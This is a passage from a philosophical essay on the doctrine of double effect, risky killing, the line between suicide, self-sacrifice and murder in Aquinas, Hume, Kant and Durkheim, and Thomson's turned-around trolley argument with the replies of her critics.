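Quinn's account gives sensible answers in these cases but has trouble with others. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, describe Jack, who wants to ask Mary out in the library without Sam sitting there. He makes up a story about music at a coffeehouse, Sam drives off to hear it, and a drunk driver kills him on the way. Jack wronged Sam slightly by lying to him and deliberately involved him in something to serve his own purpose, and Sam died as a result. By Quinn's definition this is harmful direct agency, even though Jack intended nothing worse than for Sam to leave the library.

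Quinn could reply that the harm must come from exactly the part of the plan that was useful to the agent. Jack needed Sam out of the library, but the drive killed Sam. The terror bomber could then say that he needed the children to seem dead, but actually dying harmed them. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Quinn still has to say how close the harm must be to what the agent strictly intends. They also consider requiring that the agent foresee the harm. This would clear Jack, unless knowing that there is a small chance of a harm, as there is on any drive, counts as foreseeing it.

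### Looking inward

McMahan thinks that double effect has probably become a minority view among moral philosophers. One objection has been especially damaging. Suppose that a pilot asks whether he may bomb a facility beside a hospital. If the doctrine is true, the answer seems to depend on what he would be intending. Judith Thomson thought it very strange that he should decide by "looking inward for the intention" rather than by looking at the target, the hospital and the state of the war. T. M. Scanlon makes the same point in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. If a commander asked the prime minister whether a planned raid would be permissible, the prime minister would not reply by asking whether the commander would be intending the civilian deaths.

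Thomson concluded that people confuse whether someone may do a thing with whether doing it shows him to be a bad person. In her example, a dying patient wants the only drug that will relieve his pain, which will also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and is delighted that he will soon be rid of him. That is a serious fault in the doctor, but as Scanlon says, the patient shouldn't have to wait until someone with better intentions comes on duty.

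Scanlon also tries to explain why the doctrine seemed attractive. Suppose a patient will die unless he gets a hospital's entire supply of a drug. If the same supply could save five other patients, the hospital may give it to them. If the five need organs instead, the hospital may not withhold the drug so that he dies in time to provide them. One person dies and five live in both cases. Scanlon thinks the cases differ because other people's need for the drug justifies an exception to the duty to treat him, while the usefulness of his organs does not. The doctrine seems attractive because the hospital intends his death only in the organ case, but Scanlon thinks this intention just shows that the hospital mistook the usefulness of his organs for a good reason to withhold the drug.

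Some evidence also suggests that people's moral opinions affect what they call intended. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bystander who turns the trolley onto one workman to save a rare wildflower. Many would say that he meant to kill the man, though they wouldn't say so of a bystander who did the same thing to save five people. If people decide what is permissible before they decide what is intended, the second judgement can't explain the first.

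McMahan replies to Thomson that nobody has to examine their own intentions to decide whether they may act. A conscientious pilot who asks whether he may drop the bombs usually hasn't formed an intention yet, because he is waiting for the answer. The terror bomber has formed one, and we can tell him that he may not act on it. Thomson's case of Alfred makes this reply seem harder to accept. Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner and buys something he believes is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he may surely give it to her. McMahan answers that Alfred may give it to her in light of the facts but not in light of what he believes. He adds that the rest of us should encourage Alfred to go ahead, even though this means encouraging him to do something impermissible in light of his beliefs.

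McMahan's better argument is that critics like Thomson and Scanlon already think that some facts about the agent matter. He imagines an innocent man whose enemy is about to murder him. You could stop the enemy only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you may refuse. But suppose you want the man's organs to save several other people, and you fear the enemy will damage them. Almost everyone would say that you may not shoot the man in the head yourself at the moment when he would have died anyway, even though it makes no difference to him who kills him. McMahan argues that if it matters who does the killing, the killer's intention can matter too. A critic could answer that who fired the gun is an observable fact about what happened, unlike the killer's intention.

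Moschella also objects to Scanlon's rule for war, which permits deadly force only for a military advantage such as destroying soldiers or weapons. The rule excludes killing civilians to break the enemy's will. But breaking the enemy's will might also end the war, and she objects that Scanlon simply assumes it doesn't count as a military advantage. Defenders of double effect can at least say that this tactic is wrong because it works by killing people who are no threat.

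Moschella also offers a new trolley case, in which the person on the side track is a local politician whose policies the bystander thinks harmful. She believes that he may turn the trolley to save the five, but not if he also does it to get rid of the politician. The politician's widower would certainly want to know why the bystander turned it. But if the bystander left the switch alone because he didn't trust his own motives, the five people on the main track would have a much stronger complaint.

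Thomson and Scanlon therefore seem to be right about private motives, but their objection doesn't rule out asking whether the plan needs the deaths in order to work. The prime minister can ask that without knowing what the pilot hopes for. FitzPatrick (2003) defends the doctrine in a similar way in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*. He distinguishes types of act from particular instances of them, and argues that a properly stated doctrine doesn't make permissibility depend on the character of the person acting.

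### One chance in a hundred

Cataldo (2022), in *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*, reserves the term "double effect act" for cases in which the agent foresees the bad effect, rather than being only generally aware of a risk. But the theologians who developed the principle allowed for probability. The Salamanca treatise required a stronger reason the more certain the evil was and the fewer ways there were to prevent it, and Gury said much the same. A 1 in 100 chance of killing someone therefore needs less justification than a certainty of killing them. The passages Mangan quotes from the treatise and from Gury don't specify how much less.

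In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) imagines that Allie is about to demolish a building for a commercial development. Workers have checked it and heard nothing, and the probability that someone is inside is 0.01. She blows it up and kills Bruce, who was trapped there. In a second version, she hears a voice that might be a television, and the probability is 0.8. If she goes ahead at 0.8, she treats avoiding an innocent person's death as worth at most 1.25 times the profits of the demolition, compared with at most 100 times at 0.01. Lazar thinks that going ahead at 0.01 may still be disrespectful to Bruce, but that it is clearly better. He argues that killing Bruce is a worse wrong at the higher probability, even though Bruce dies in both versions.

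If proportionality were a matter of expected value, a 1 in 100 chance of death would need a benefit worth a hundredth of a life. If a death counts as −1,000,000 and a day's climbing as +10, that benefit equals a thousand days of climbing. Moschella would reject this calculation, but her fairness test is also strict. Allie should ask whether she would press the plunger if her own family might be in the building. A firm that demolished a hundred buildings a year at this level of risk would kill about one person a year, and most people would want it to search the buildings again. The doctrine also requires keeping harm as small as possible, so if another hour's search would cut the risk to 1 in 1,000, a tight schedule wouldn't justify skipping it. Aquinas thought that a man who accidentally kills someone while doing lawful work is guilty only if he failed to take due care.

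Someone can intend a death that is very unlikely to happen. The bad shot with one chance in 1,000 of hitting his enemy is still trying to kill him, and the traditional doctrine forbids the attempt however small the chance. A side effect also remains unintended even when it is very likely, though some lawyers treat near-certain side effects as intended, an idea known as oblique intent. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) defines it formally, and one way to obliquely intend a side effect under this definition is to act when its probability is above some threshold between 0 and 1. The threshold prevents people who put bombs on planes from pleading that the deaths were incidental. But the tactical bomber is sure that the children will die, which puts the probability above any such threshold, so a defender of double effect can't use this definition without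 losing the distinction between the two pilots.

People can also intend a risk without intending the harm. A parent who throws a child from the window of a burning building doesn't intend the child to die. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such people do intend to impose a risk of death, because the dangerous act is their means of rescue. The same is true of a surgeon who performs a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise certainly die. If the doctrine treated a risk of death as itself a harm that nobody may use as a means, it would forbid both rescues. If it forbids only intended death, it misses what is worst about a kidnapper who spins the cylinder of a revolver and pulls the trigger at a hostage's head to frighten the family into paying. He wants the hostage alive so that he can collect the ransom. The doctrine can still condemn him because he lacks a good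 enough reason, but Quinn's idea of direct agency better explains what is wrong, which is that he is using the hostage, unlike the surgeon, who is trying to save the patient.

### Whose life it is

The four conditions don't distinguish harm to oneself from harm to others. Aquinas condemns suicide, which he discusses under the same heading as killing other people. Mangan says that the doctrine applies to injuries to oneself as well as to others. He says that by the early seventeenth century, theologians commonly used it to decide when a person may expose himself to mortal danger for a good cause. His oldest example is Eleazar, a soldier in the First Book of Maccabees, who thought the enemy king was riding an elephant and stabbed it from underneath, foreseeing that it would fall on him.

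The same goes for what counts as intended. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade saves his comrades by absorbing the blast with his body. Shelly Kagan observed that if someone else had shoved him onto it, we would say that whoever shoved him intended the harm, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the soldier who jumps must intend it too. Moschella thinks that the soldier intends only to muffle the explosion, and she makes the equivalent claim about pushing someone off a footbridge. They disagree about whether the harm is intended, but they agree that it doesn't matter whether the victim jumped or was pushed.

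Aquinas distinguishes between oneself and others in one place, and his distinction is the reverse of the self-other asymmetry. He says that a man needn't give up defending himself to spare his attacker, because he is bound to take more care of his own life than of another's. Cavanaugh (1995) takes this to mean that someone who won't defend himself, for fear of endangering the attacker, may be taking too little responsibility for the life entrusted to him. Aquinas thought that people owe themselves the most, so Slote's puzzle about why they seem to owe themselves nothing would not have troubled him.

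Any permission to do to oneself what one may not do to others has to come from consent or from proportionality. On Moschella's view, consent can't lift the ban on intended harm, so a surgeon may not cut out a patient's healthy heart even if the patient begs him to. Quinn's version of the doctrine leaves more room for consent, because it covers only cases in which the agent violates someone's rights. Fischer and colleagues point out that without this limit, Quinn's version would count a commander in a just war as a direct agent of harm whenever he ordered his own troops into battle. Quinn's special objection to using someone doesn't apply to a volunteer who has waived his right not to face the danger, or to the climber, who chose the danger himself.

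In Moschella's version, the difference between harming oneself and harming others comes from fairness. Pushing a man in front of the trolley is unfair to him, while jumping in front of it yourself is heroic, unless you have dependants to whom it would be unfair. The speeding driver is likewise unfair to the pedestrian, while the climber isn't unfair to anyone if he has no family. But Moschella also forbids people to put one basic good, such as play, arbitrarily ahead of another, such as life. Mill would have left the climber free to risk the loose rock, but on Moschella's view the climber does wrong by going up if the pleasure is too slight for a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, even though nobody else would be hurt.

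## What separates suicide from self-sacrifice, and both from murder?

If the climber falls to his death, people may call him reckless, but hardly anyone will call his death a suicide. They are less sure about a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, though most would rather call his death a sacrifice. The word people choose tends to express a moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suicide* notes that most people say Hitler died by suicide and Socrates, who died under a court's order, did not. If "suicide" meant wrongful self-killing, much as "murder" means wrongful killing of someone else, suicide would be impermissible by definition. Many philosophers have therefore looked for a definition that leaves open whether suicide is ever permissible.

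### Knowing and intending

Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, needed a definition of suicide that would let him compare rates across European countries. In *Suicide* (1897), he applied the word to any death that results from something the victim did, or failed to do, knowing that it would kill him, whether or not he wanted to die. Durkheim left out the wish to die partly because nobody can reliably observe another person's intentions, and people are often wrong about their own. He also thought that people who give up their lives for different reasons are doing the same kind of thing. A soldier who goes to certain death to save his regiment doesn't wish to die, but by Durkheim's definition he commits suicide, as does a merchant who kills himself to avoid bankruptcy. So do a martyr and a mother who knowingly dies for her child.

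The other main definition requires that the person intend to die. In the Stanford entry's rough version, a person's behaviour is suicidal if he believes it will hasten his death and intends to die by it. Some philosophers add that he must not have been coerced, which would exclude a spy who kills himself to escape torture. The entry gives a reason to doubt this condition, which is that someone forced to sing is still singing.

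Durkheim's definition is too broad if we think the soldier's death is not a suicide. It is also too narrow, because it requires the person to know that he will die. Many people who try to end their lives are ambivalent about dying and far from certain that they will, so on a strict reading the definition excludes those of them who die. The intention definition handles these cases better.

Someone who dies running a high risk for money or pleasure isn't a suicide under either definition. Suppose a stuntman takes a job with a 90% chance of killing him because the fee would change his life. He doesn't know that he will die, and he hopes to live and spend the money. But Durkheim thought that a daredevil, or a rescuer who isn't sure to die, differs from a suicide only in degree, and he called such deaths "embryonic suicide". If the stunt were certain to kill the man and the fee went to his children,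 Durkheim would call his death a suicide. Under the intention definition, it would be a suicide only if he was trying to die.

### The grenade and the refusal to recant

A soldier who covers a grenade knowing that it will kill him dies by suicide on Durkheim's definition. On the intention definition, the answer depends on whether he intends his death or only intends to muffle the blast, a dispute familiar from the doctrine of double effect. His wanting to save his comrades and not to die doesn't settle the question, because hardly anyone wants death for its own sake. A person in despair usually wants relief from suffering. Some philosophers conclude that the soldier, who goes ahead although he is almost certain to die, endorses his death in the circumstances and therefore intends it.

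A better test is whether the person's plan would have failed if he had lived. If the soldier's body stops the blast and he survives, his plan has worked. But someone who tries to die to escape his suffering and survives has failed in his plan, even if he is later glad of it. The test therefore implies that the soldier doesn't intend to die, as most people would wish. The problem of closeness remains, though, because someone in despair could say that he needed only to stop feeling anything, not to die.

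Other sacrifices are easier to classify. The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *Francisco de Vitoria* describes the sixteenth-century theologian's example of a man who gives up his share of bread to save someone else. The bread saves the other person and the giver's death contributes nothing, so it would be better if the giver found another loaf and survived.

A death can also be both a suicide and a self-sacrifice, where self-sacrifice means accepting a grave harm to oneself for the good of others. David Hume, in *Of Suicide*, described a conspirator for the public good who expects to break under torture and kills himself so that he can't betray the plot. He intends to die, because only his death will keep the secret safe, and he does it for other people. A death is a suicide because the person intends to die, and it is also a self-sacrifice if he means to help others by it. The two words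 seem like opposites mainly because people use one to condemn and the other to praise.

The martyr who refuses to recant does less to bring about his own death than the soldier does, because somebody else kills him. The philosopher John Finnis holds that the martyr's death is a side effect of refusing to do wrong. Stempsey's *Laying Down One's Life for Oneself* (1998) also uses double effect to explain how the Catholic tradition separates martyrdom from suicide. Głowala's *Martyrdom, Suicide and Absolute Negative Norms* (2015) discusses Jerzy Popiełuszko, a priest close to the Polish trade union Solidarity, whom agents of the communist government murdered in 1984. On Finnis's account, Popiełuszko refused to stop preaching and accepted that he might be killed for it.

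Głowala objects that this makes death too incidental. For Aquinas, martyrdom consists in enduring death for the sake of truth and faith, so a martyr's death is part of what he does, not merely something that happens to him. Death is part of what "martyrdom" means, but that doesn't show that martyrs aim to die. A soldier must be wounded to become a wounded veteran, but he need not have wanted to be wounded. If Popiełuszko's killers had let him go, his preaching would still have served its purpose. Durkheim's own example is an iconoclast who commits a capital crime in the hope of becoming a martyr, and a pardon would have ruined his plan. Głowala accepts a distinction of this kind, since she says that people who provoke others into killing them intend to be killed and are not martyrs.

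### Three arguments and Hume's replies

Aquinas condemned suicide in *Whether it is lawful to kill oneself?*, two articles before his discussion of self-defence. He gave three arguments:

1. Everything naturally loves itself and tries to stay in existence, so suicide goes against nature and against the love that a person owes himself.
2. Every person is part of a community and injures it by killing himself.
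3. Life is a gift from God that remains under God's power. Whoever takes his own life sins against God, as someone who kills another man's slave sins against the slave's master.

Aquinas took the second argument from Aristotle, who had also said that nobody can do himself an injustice. Aquinas partly agreed. He held that suicide is unjust to God and the community, but that it is a sin against oneself because it fails in the love a person should have for himself.

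Aquinas could easily defend martyrs, because he thought it brave to let oneself be killed for the sake of virtue. Samson, who brought a building down on himself and his enemies, was a harder case. Aquinas repeated Augustine's explanation that the Holy Spirit had secretly ordered it. Since he didn't argue instead that Samson intended only his enemies' deaths, he apparently didn't think that Samson's purpose was enough to excuse him.

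Hume argued that if suicide is wrong, it must breach a duty to God, to other people or to oneself, and that it need not breach any of them. In his view, God governs the world through general laws and lets all creatures use their powers to change the course of events. If shortening a life usurps God's role, so does lengthening one by turning aside a falling stone. Hume added that if a man's life isn't his own, endangering it must be as criminal as ending it, and nobody could be a hero for running into danger for his friends.

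The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Suicide* (1912) says God lends people their lives to use, so they may risk them for a good enough reason but may not destroy them. A person may nurse plague victims even if he expects to die of the disease, and a workman may climb on a roof, because the good they do makes up for the danger. But it is a sin to risk death to win a bet or to display courage. By this standard, stuntmen and climbers would need to justify the risks they take.

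Hume said that a man who leaves life does society no harm and "only ceases to do good". He argued that society's claims on a man depend on what it does for him in return, and that he needn't suffer greatly to give the public some small advantage. This is a reasonable answer to Aquinas's argument about the community, but it ignores the family. The Stanford entry describes the grief, guilt, anger and loneliness that relatives often suffer after a suicide. "Ceases to do good" is a poor description of these harms, though they don't show that every suicide is wrong, since some people leave nobody behind.

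Hume also thought that a person who had become a burden to society might do something praiseworthy by dying. One problem is that depressed people often misjudge whether others want them. He was similarly overconfident about duties to oneself, believing that the fear of death is so strong that nobody ever threw away a life worth keeping. But the Stanford entry reports that depression can make people misjudge their prospects and see only their present suffering, and that the impulse to die is often brief and passes by itself. At most, Hume showed that suicide isn't always wrong, not that people who want to die are usually right about their lives.

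### Kant and the smallpox

Immanuel Kant thought that suicide would be wrong even if it hurt nobody else. The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *Immanuel Kant* collects his main discussions of it. In one argument, he imagines a man who, out of self-love, adopts the principle of shortening his life when it promises more trouble than satisfaction. Kant argues that this principle could not be a law of nature, because nature would contradict itself if the feeling that exists to further life also destroyed it. In another argument, he says that people must never treat humanity, in themselves or in anyone else, merely as a means. In his view, someone who kills himself to escape his troubles uses himself as a means of keeping life tolerable until it ends, and destroys a being capable of morality.

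Both arguments are about escaping one's own troubles, so they don't cover the soldier or the martyr. Kant didn't think life was the most important thing. In his lectures he said that a person should give up his life before acting immorally, and that soldiers who die in battle are victims of fate and not suicides. He counted a death as suicide only if the person intended to destroy himself, so a man who shortens his life by drinking is guilty only of imprudence. But he called it "base" to risk one's life for private purposes, a much harsher view of the climber than Mill's.

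In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant raised some hard cases without resolving them. He asked whether Curtius, a Roman hero, committed self-murder by plunging to certain death to save his country, and whether a man with rabies did wrong by killing himself for fear of harming others. He also asked about a king who carried the means to kill himself in war, so that no captor could force him to agree to terms that would harm his state.

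Kant's last question was about smallpox inoculation, which at the time could mean deliberately giving someone the disease in the hope of a mild case. Hume had mentioned that French superstition called the practice impious. Kant saw that a man who has himself inoculated risks his life to preserve it. But he thought the man's position more doubtful than a sailor's, because the man brings the disease on himself, while the sailor doesn't cause the storm.

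Ramsauer (2026), in *Kant's Casuistical Questions*, reports that according to Kant's handwritten notes, a man who accepts inoculation against smallpox is open to the charge of suicide, even though inoculation seems an excellent way to fulfil any duty to preserve one's life. Suppose that inoculation kills 1 person in 100, and that 10 in 100 would otherwise die of smallpox. Anyone who accepts it cuts his chance of dying of the disease from 10% to 1%. But he also willingly risks his life, and according to the notes, better odds of survival are only an advantage, which can't outweigh a moral duty. Ramsauer also says that Kant condemns both Curtius and the man with rabies in his lectures. Oggionni (2017), in *Kantische Antworten auf Kants kasuistische Fragen*, also reads Kant's ethics as strict, but concludes that nobody can identify Kant's own answers to such questions.

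If Kant did forbid inoculation, the prohibition is hard to reconcile with the rest of what he said. A man who gets inoculated does not intend to destroy himself. Kant also allowed a man to have a foot amputated to save his life, and an amputation is a danger that he brings on himself. The comparison with the sailor relies on the difference between causing a threat and being exposed to one. That difference matters when one person causes the threat and another faces it. A doctor who secretly infected an unwilling patient, for example, would wrong him, even at these odds. But when the same man faces the danger either way, from inoculation or from going without it, it is hard to see why he should choose the larger danger merely because he didn't cause it.

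Dowie (2022), in *Suicide and Homicide*, argues that if Kant's appeal to a law of self-preservation rules out suicide, it also rules out risking one's life to save others, so it would be wrong to be a firefighter. Since that is absurd, Dowie concludes that suicide isn't always wrong. This is a good objection to Kant's argument about nature, but in general a ban on killing oneself need not be a ban on risking one's life. Everyone accepts that people may drive carefully even though they might kill a pedestrian, and nobody concludes from this that murder is sometimes all right.

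### What makes murder worse

Aquinas thought suicide was worse than murder. He called it the most grievous way of taking a life, because a person owes the greatest love to himself, and the most dangerous, because it leaves no time to repent. Few people today would agree with this ranking, but it follows if people owe the greatest love to themselves.

Several traditional arguments condemn suicide and murder alike. If human life is sacred, it is wrong to take one's own life as well as someone else's. Augustine applied the commandment against killing to suicide because a man who kills himself kills a man. Either act deprives a community of a member, and Kant's principle about humanity applies to oneself and to others in the same words. The argument that God owns human life also makes the two acts equally wrong, but it gives a strange account of murder. In Aquinas's comparison, someone who kills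 a slave sins against the master, which leaves out the wrong done to the slave. The idea that life is a gift explains murder better, since a murderer takes the gift from its recipient, whereas someone who ends his own life gives it up.

Kant also argued that a man who is always ready to die can't be deterred from any crime. This argument would count equally against the martyr.

The loss to others can't explain why murder is worse than suicide, either. Both leave families grieving, and the Stanford entry describes grief after a suicide as especially hard. Killing a hermit whom nobody would miss would still be murder.

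That leaves consent and rights, which are closely connected. A murder victim has a right not to be killed by others, and he hasn't waived it. Hume relied on something like this in a footnote, where he said that the commandment forbids only the killing of others, "over whose life we have no authority". His argument about God can't support this distinction, because if it is innocent to alter the course of nature, a murderer offends providence no more than a suicide does. Hume also needed the idea that each person has authority over his own life and nobody else's. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt's theory, on which people can waive their rights against themselves, fits this idea well.

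In Dowie's example, a soldier who throws herself into the line of fire to save others may deserve praise, but if she throws her comrade into it, she deserves blame. In both cases, one soldier dies, the others live, and her purpose is the same. If the comrade had volunteered and asked to be pushed, the act would look much more like self-sacrifice than murder.

Consent has to be genuine, though. A martyr who accepts death instead of recanting consents only as a robbed man consents to hand over his wallet, so his killer is still a murderer. If a person wants to die because of an illness that distorts his judgement, or will feel differently next week, his decision may not count as genuine consent either. He isn't his own murderer, because whatever undermines his consent usually undermines his responsibility too. But other people have a strong reason to step in, because death is irreversible,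 and someone who has thought it through loses much less by being stopped for a while than a confused person loses by dying. Dowie argues that on Kant's view nobody may enforce another person's duties to himself, but also allows force to protect people whose mental capacity is diminished. People may stop a murderer however clearly he is thinking.

In the table below, "intended" refers to the intentions of the person whose choice the case describes.

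| Case | Who dies | Is the death intended? | Did the person who dies consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person in despair ends his life | The person himself | Yes | Often doubtful |
| A conspirator dies to protect the plot | The conspirator | Yes | Yes, though under threat |
| A soldier covers a grenade | The soldier | Disputed | Yes |
| A soldier pushes a comrade onto a grenade | The comrade | Disputed | No |
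| A man gives away his last bread | The giver | No | Yes |
| A martyr refuses to recant | The martyr | No, though his killer intends it | No, he accepts it under threat |
| A man dies of inoculation | The man himself | No | To the risk |
| A climber falls | The climber | No | To the risk |
| A doctor ends a patient's life at his request | The patient | Yes | Yes, if he is thinking clearly |
| A speeding driver hits a pedestrian | The pedestrian | No | No |
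| A murderer shoots his enemy | The enemy | Yes | No |

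## Must one bear a harm oneself before letting it fall on another?

Most people think it would be heroic for a soldier to throw himself on a grenade, but not wrong for him to refuse. It is less clear whether someone who refuses to bear the harm a rescue requires may impose it on another person. Judith Thomson came to believe that they may not, which led her to reject her best-known opinion, that a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five workmen and onto one. *Murderer At The Switch* (Mahon, 2021) traces the change to Alex Friedman, one of Thomson's graduate students, who examined philosophers' explanations of why the bystander may turn the trolley but may not push a heavy man off a footbridge. Friedman found that none of them worked, and concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley either.

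### A third track

In "Turning the Trolley" (2008), Thomson gave the bystander an extra option. If he throws the switch to the right, the trolley kills one workman. If he throws it to the left, it kills the bystander himself, who is standing on that track. If he does nothing, it kills the five. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who wants to do a good deed, and could pay for it himself, may do it only if he does pay. So the bystander may not turn the trolley onto the workman when he could turn it onto himself.
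2. Nobody has to die to save five strangers. So the bystander may do nothing.
3. Now take away the track on which he stands. If he wouldn't have turned the trolley onto himself, he can't decently make the workman pay a price that he would have refused to pay.
4. If he would have turned it onto himself, he still can't assume that the workman is equally generous. The workman needn't agree to die, and the bystander has an acceptable alternative, which is to do nothing.
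5. So no bystander may turn the trolley onto the workman, whatever he would have done with a third track.

Thomson thought that a bystander may not kill one person to save five, either at the switch or on the footbridge, because killing is worse than letting die, as Philippa Foot had said. If she is right, there was never a trolley problem. The driver of the trolley, however, will kill someone whatever he does, so Thomson thought he must steer it towards the one workman or, if he can, make it hit himself instead.

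The first step sounds right when the cost is money, since a man who wants to give to famine relief has to use his own. But it seems wrong when the harm is so small that anyone ought to bear it. In *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, Shaver (2011) supposes that he could save five people by letting his own toenail be blackened, and refuses. He can't then decently blacken someone else's toenail to save them, but he should do it anyway, because otherwise five people will die. Shaver also imagines a president who dodged the draft when he was young. The president may be in no position to send others to war, but whether he may bring back the draft depends on the reasons for and against having one, not on his past.

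Thomson could answer that everyone has a duty to give up a toenail to save five lives, but nobody has a duty to give up his own life. The principle would then be that a person may impose a harm on someone else only if he would have had a duty to bear it himself. Shaver replies that this principle still needs an explanation. If the bystander may refuse to die because people are morally permitted to favour their own lives, that permission concerns his own life and gives him no reason to put the workman's life ahead of the lives of the five.

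Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, argues that Thomson confuses imposing a harm on someone with demanding that he volunteer for it. A bystander who won't die for the five would be a hypocrite if he told the workman to sacrifice himself, but that doesn't show it would be wrong for him to turn the trolley. People often impose harms that they would refuse to bear themselves and aren't required to bear. A witness may give evidence that convicts a man, though neither of them would have to testify against himself. Someone raising funds for a cause may drive a rival out of business by competing well, though he would never close his own business for the same cause. In the example closest to the trolley, someone puts a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill another person. Kamm thinks he may do this even if he wouldn't do it if the trolley would bounce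 towards him instead.

Another of Kamm's cases is a stronger objection. Suppose that five people are drowning and you need your life preserver to stay afloat. You may keep it. But if you don't need it, and could give it either to the five or to one other swimmer, you may give it to the five. The one will then drown against his will, a harm you wouldn't have accepted yourself to save the five. Thomson would say that you only let him die, while the bystander would kill the workman. That is true, and Kamm agrees that it matters. But then, if turning the trolley is wrong, it is wrong because it kills the workman rather than letting him die, and the principle about bearing harms oneself doesn't help explain why.

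In 2009 FitzPatrick objected to Thomson's account of what it means to treat the workman as an equal. On Thomson's view, the bystander does so only if he would be willing to sacrifice himself for the same end. FitzPatrick thought the bystander need only accept that the workman would have the same right to turn the trolley onto him if they changed places. Di Nucci, in *Trolleys and Double Effect in Experimental Ethics*, calls this the law of the jungle, because it allows whoever happens to be at the switch to kill the other. He also asks whether the bystander, if he were on the side track, would have to let himself be killed.

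Kamm can answer Di Nucci's question. In her view, a person may resist even a permissible act, so the workman may send the trolley back if he has the means. Luck decides who is on which track as well as who is at the switch. Someone who was equally likely to be any of the six people on the tracks would have a 5 in 6 chance of dying if nobody could turn the trolley, and a 1 in 6 chance if somebody always did. FitzPatrick's later chapter, *Shunted trolleys and other diversions* (2023), also appeals to risk. In Lillehammer's summary, he argues that people who use public spaces share the risk of losing innocent lives there, and that reasonable norms for sharing it allow the bystander to turn the trolley. But better odds of survival can't be the whole explanation, because a rule that allowed bystanders to push people off footbridges would improve everyone's odds just as much.

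The fourth step concerns the bystander who would have died for the five. FitzPatrick says that Thomson begs the question here, since people who think he may turn the trolley already know that the workman hasn't agreed to it. Shaver adds that if the lack of consent settled the matter, Thomson wouldn't have needed a third track. Di Nucci gives the step a different basis. Thomson describes a man who hears that five strangers need organs and immediately offers all of his, and says that she wouldn't be proud of her children if they valued their lives so little. Di Nucci concludes that dying for strangers has no moral value, so a person may throw away his own life for them but not somebody else's. This is hard to accept, because it would mean that a rescuer who drowns in the surf did nothing of value by going in. And even if it were foolish for someone to die for five strangers, saving them would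 still be good for the five.

Kamm also doubts that a verdict about three options carries over to two. You may kill a murderer if that is the only way to stop him, but not if you can stop him by shooting him in the leg. Likewise, a bystander who has to choose between himself and the workman might owe the workman a fairness that he doesn't owe when his own life isn't at stake. Thomson's verdict about the three options is itself odd. Shaver ranks turning the trolley onto oneself as best, turning it onto the workman as second best, and doing nothing as worst. Someone who is too frightened to do what is best should normally do what is second best, but Thomson would have him do what is worst. Simkulet (2013), in *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation*, makes a similar complaint. Whichever way the bystander turns the trolley, he gives up one life to save five, so it is strange that Thomson groups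 dying for the five with letting them die.

Thomson also rejects the idea that the bystander could be fair by tossing a coin to decide whether he or the workman dies. Shaver reports that she thinks it unfair to give someone an even chance of dying for the sake of a good deed that one is free not to do. This extends her argument from certain deaths to risks, where it is harder to believe. Nobody thinks a retired doctor should stay at home for the sake of the pedestrians she would pass while driving to a sick neighbour at night, even though she has no duty to go and her driving puts each of them at a small risk.

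Kamm suggests a possibly better argument for Thomson's conclusion. A trolley is heading for eight people. A bystander can turn it left, where it will kill one person, or right, where it will block the path he needs to save five others, whom only he can reach. Kamm thinks he should turn it right and let the five die. But if he may not kill one person rather than let five die here, why may he do so in the ordinary case? Her tentative answer is that people have a complaint if a trolley runs them over, but not if they lose help to which they had no claim. She extends this to a trolley pushed only by the wind, where there is nobody to complain about, so "complaint" seems to mean little more than that the trolley is going to hit them.

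Even if Thomson's conclusion were true, it wouldn't solve the trolley problem. Suppose the driver can save the five only by pressing a button that topples a man off a bridge and into the trolley's path. On Thomson's view, he should kill the one man because he will otherwise kill five. But Kamm thinks he may not press the button, just as a bystander may not push the man. If Kamm is right, whether the driver may kill one person to avoid killing five still depends on how that person dies.

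By contrast, Helen Frowe argues that the bystander must turn the trolley onto the workman. According to Lillehammer, her argument depends on a duty to prevent harm whenever one can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable burden. Peter Graham argues in *Thomson's Trolley Problem* (2017) that Thomson was wrong to change her mind, but he also rejects this duty and thinks the bystander may leave the switch alone.

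Thomson was right that there is something ugly about a man who could turn the trolley onto himself but turns it onto the workman instead. *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem* also found that people who have just considered the option of turning the trolley onto themselves are less willing to turn it onto the workman in the ordinary case, where that option is absent. But this may be a judgement about the man's character. Thomson argued that it is permissible for a doctor to give a patient the drug he needs even if the doctor is glad to be rid of him. By the same reasoning, it is permissible for a coward to save five people by turning the trolley onto the workman.

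### Ducking and shielding

People in danger seem to have more freedom to let a harm pass to someone else than the bystander at an ordinary switch, who is in no danger. Christopher Boorse and Roy Sorensen examined the limits of this freedom in "Ducking Harm" (1988), which begins with the joke about two campers who meet a bear. One reaches for his running shoes. When the other points out that nobody can outrun a bear, he replies that he only has to outrun his friend.

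Suppose a gunman fires at a woman in a queue. If she steps aside, the bullet will kill the man behind her. If she pulls him in front of her instead, it will also kill him. She knows that either way she will live and he will die. Most people think she may step aside but may not use him as a shield. A theory based only on results can't easily explain this difference, since the same person dies in both cases.

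One explanation is that she kills the man if she uses him as a shield but only lets him die if she steps aside. On this view, stepping aside is letting him die, even though it is something she does and he would have lived if she hadn't, because she is withdrawing the protection her own body gave him. Kamm says something similar about a bystander whose own life-support machine is keeping five people alive. If he disconnects it, he lets them die rather than killing them, provided he was free not to help them. If the woman were the man's bodyguard, she would have a duty to protect him, and most people would blame her for stepping aside.

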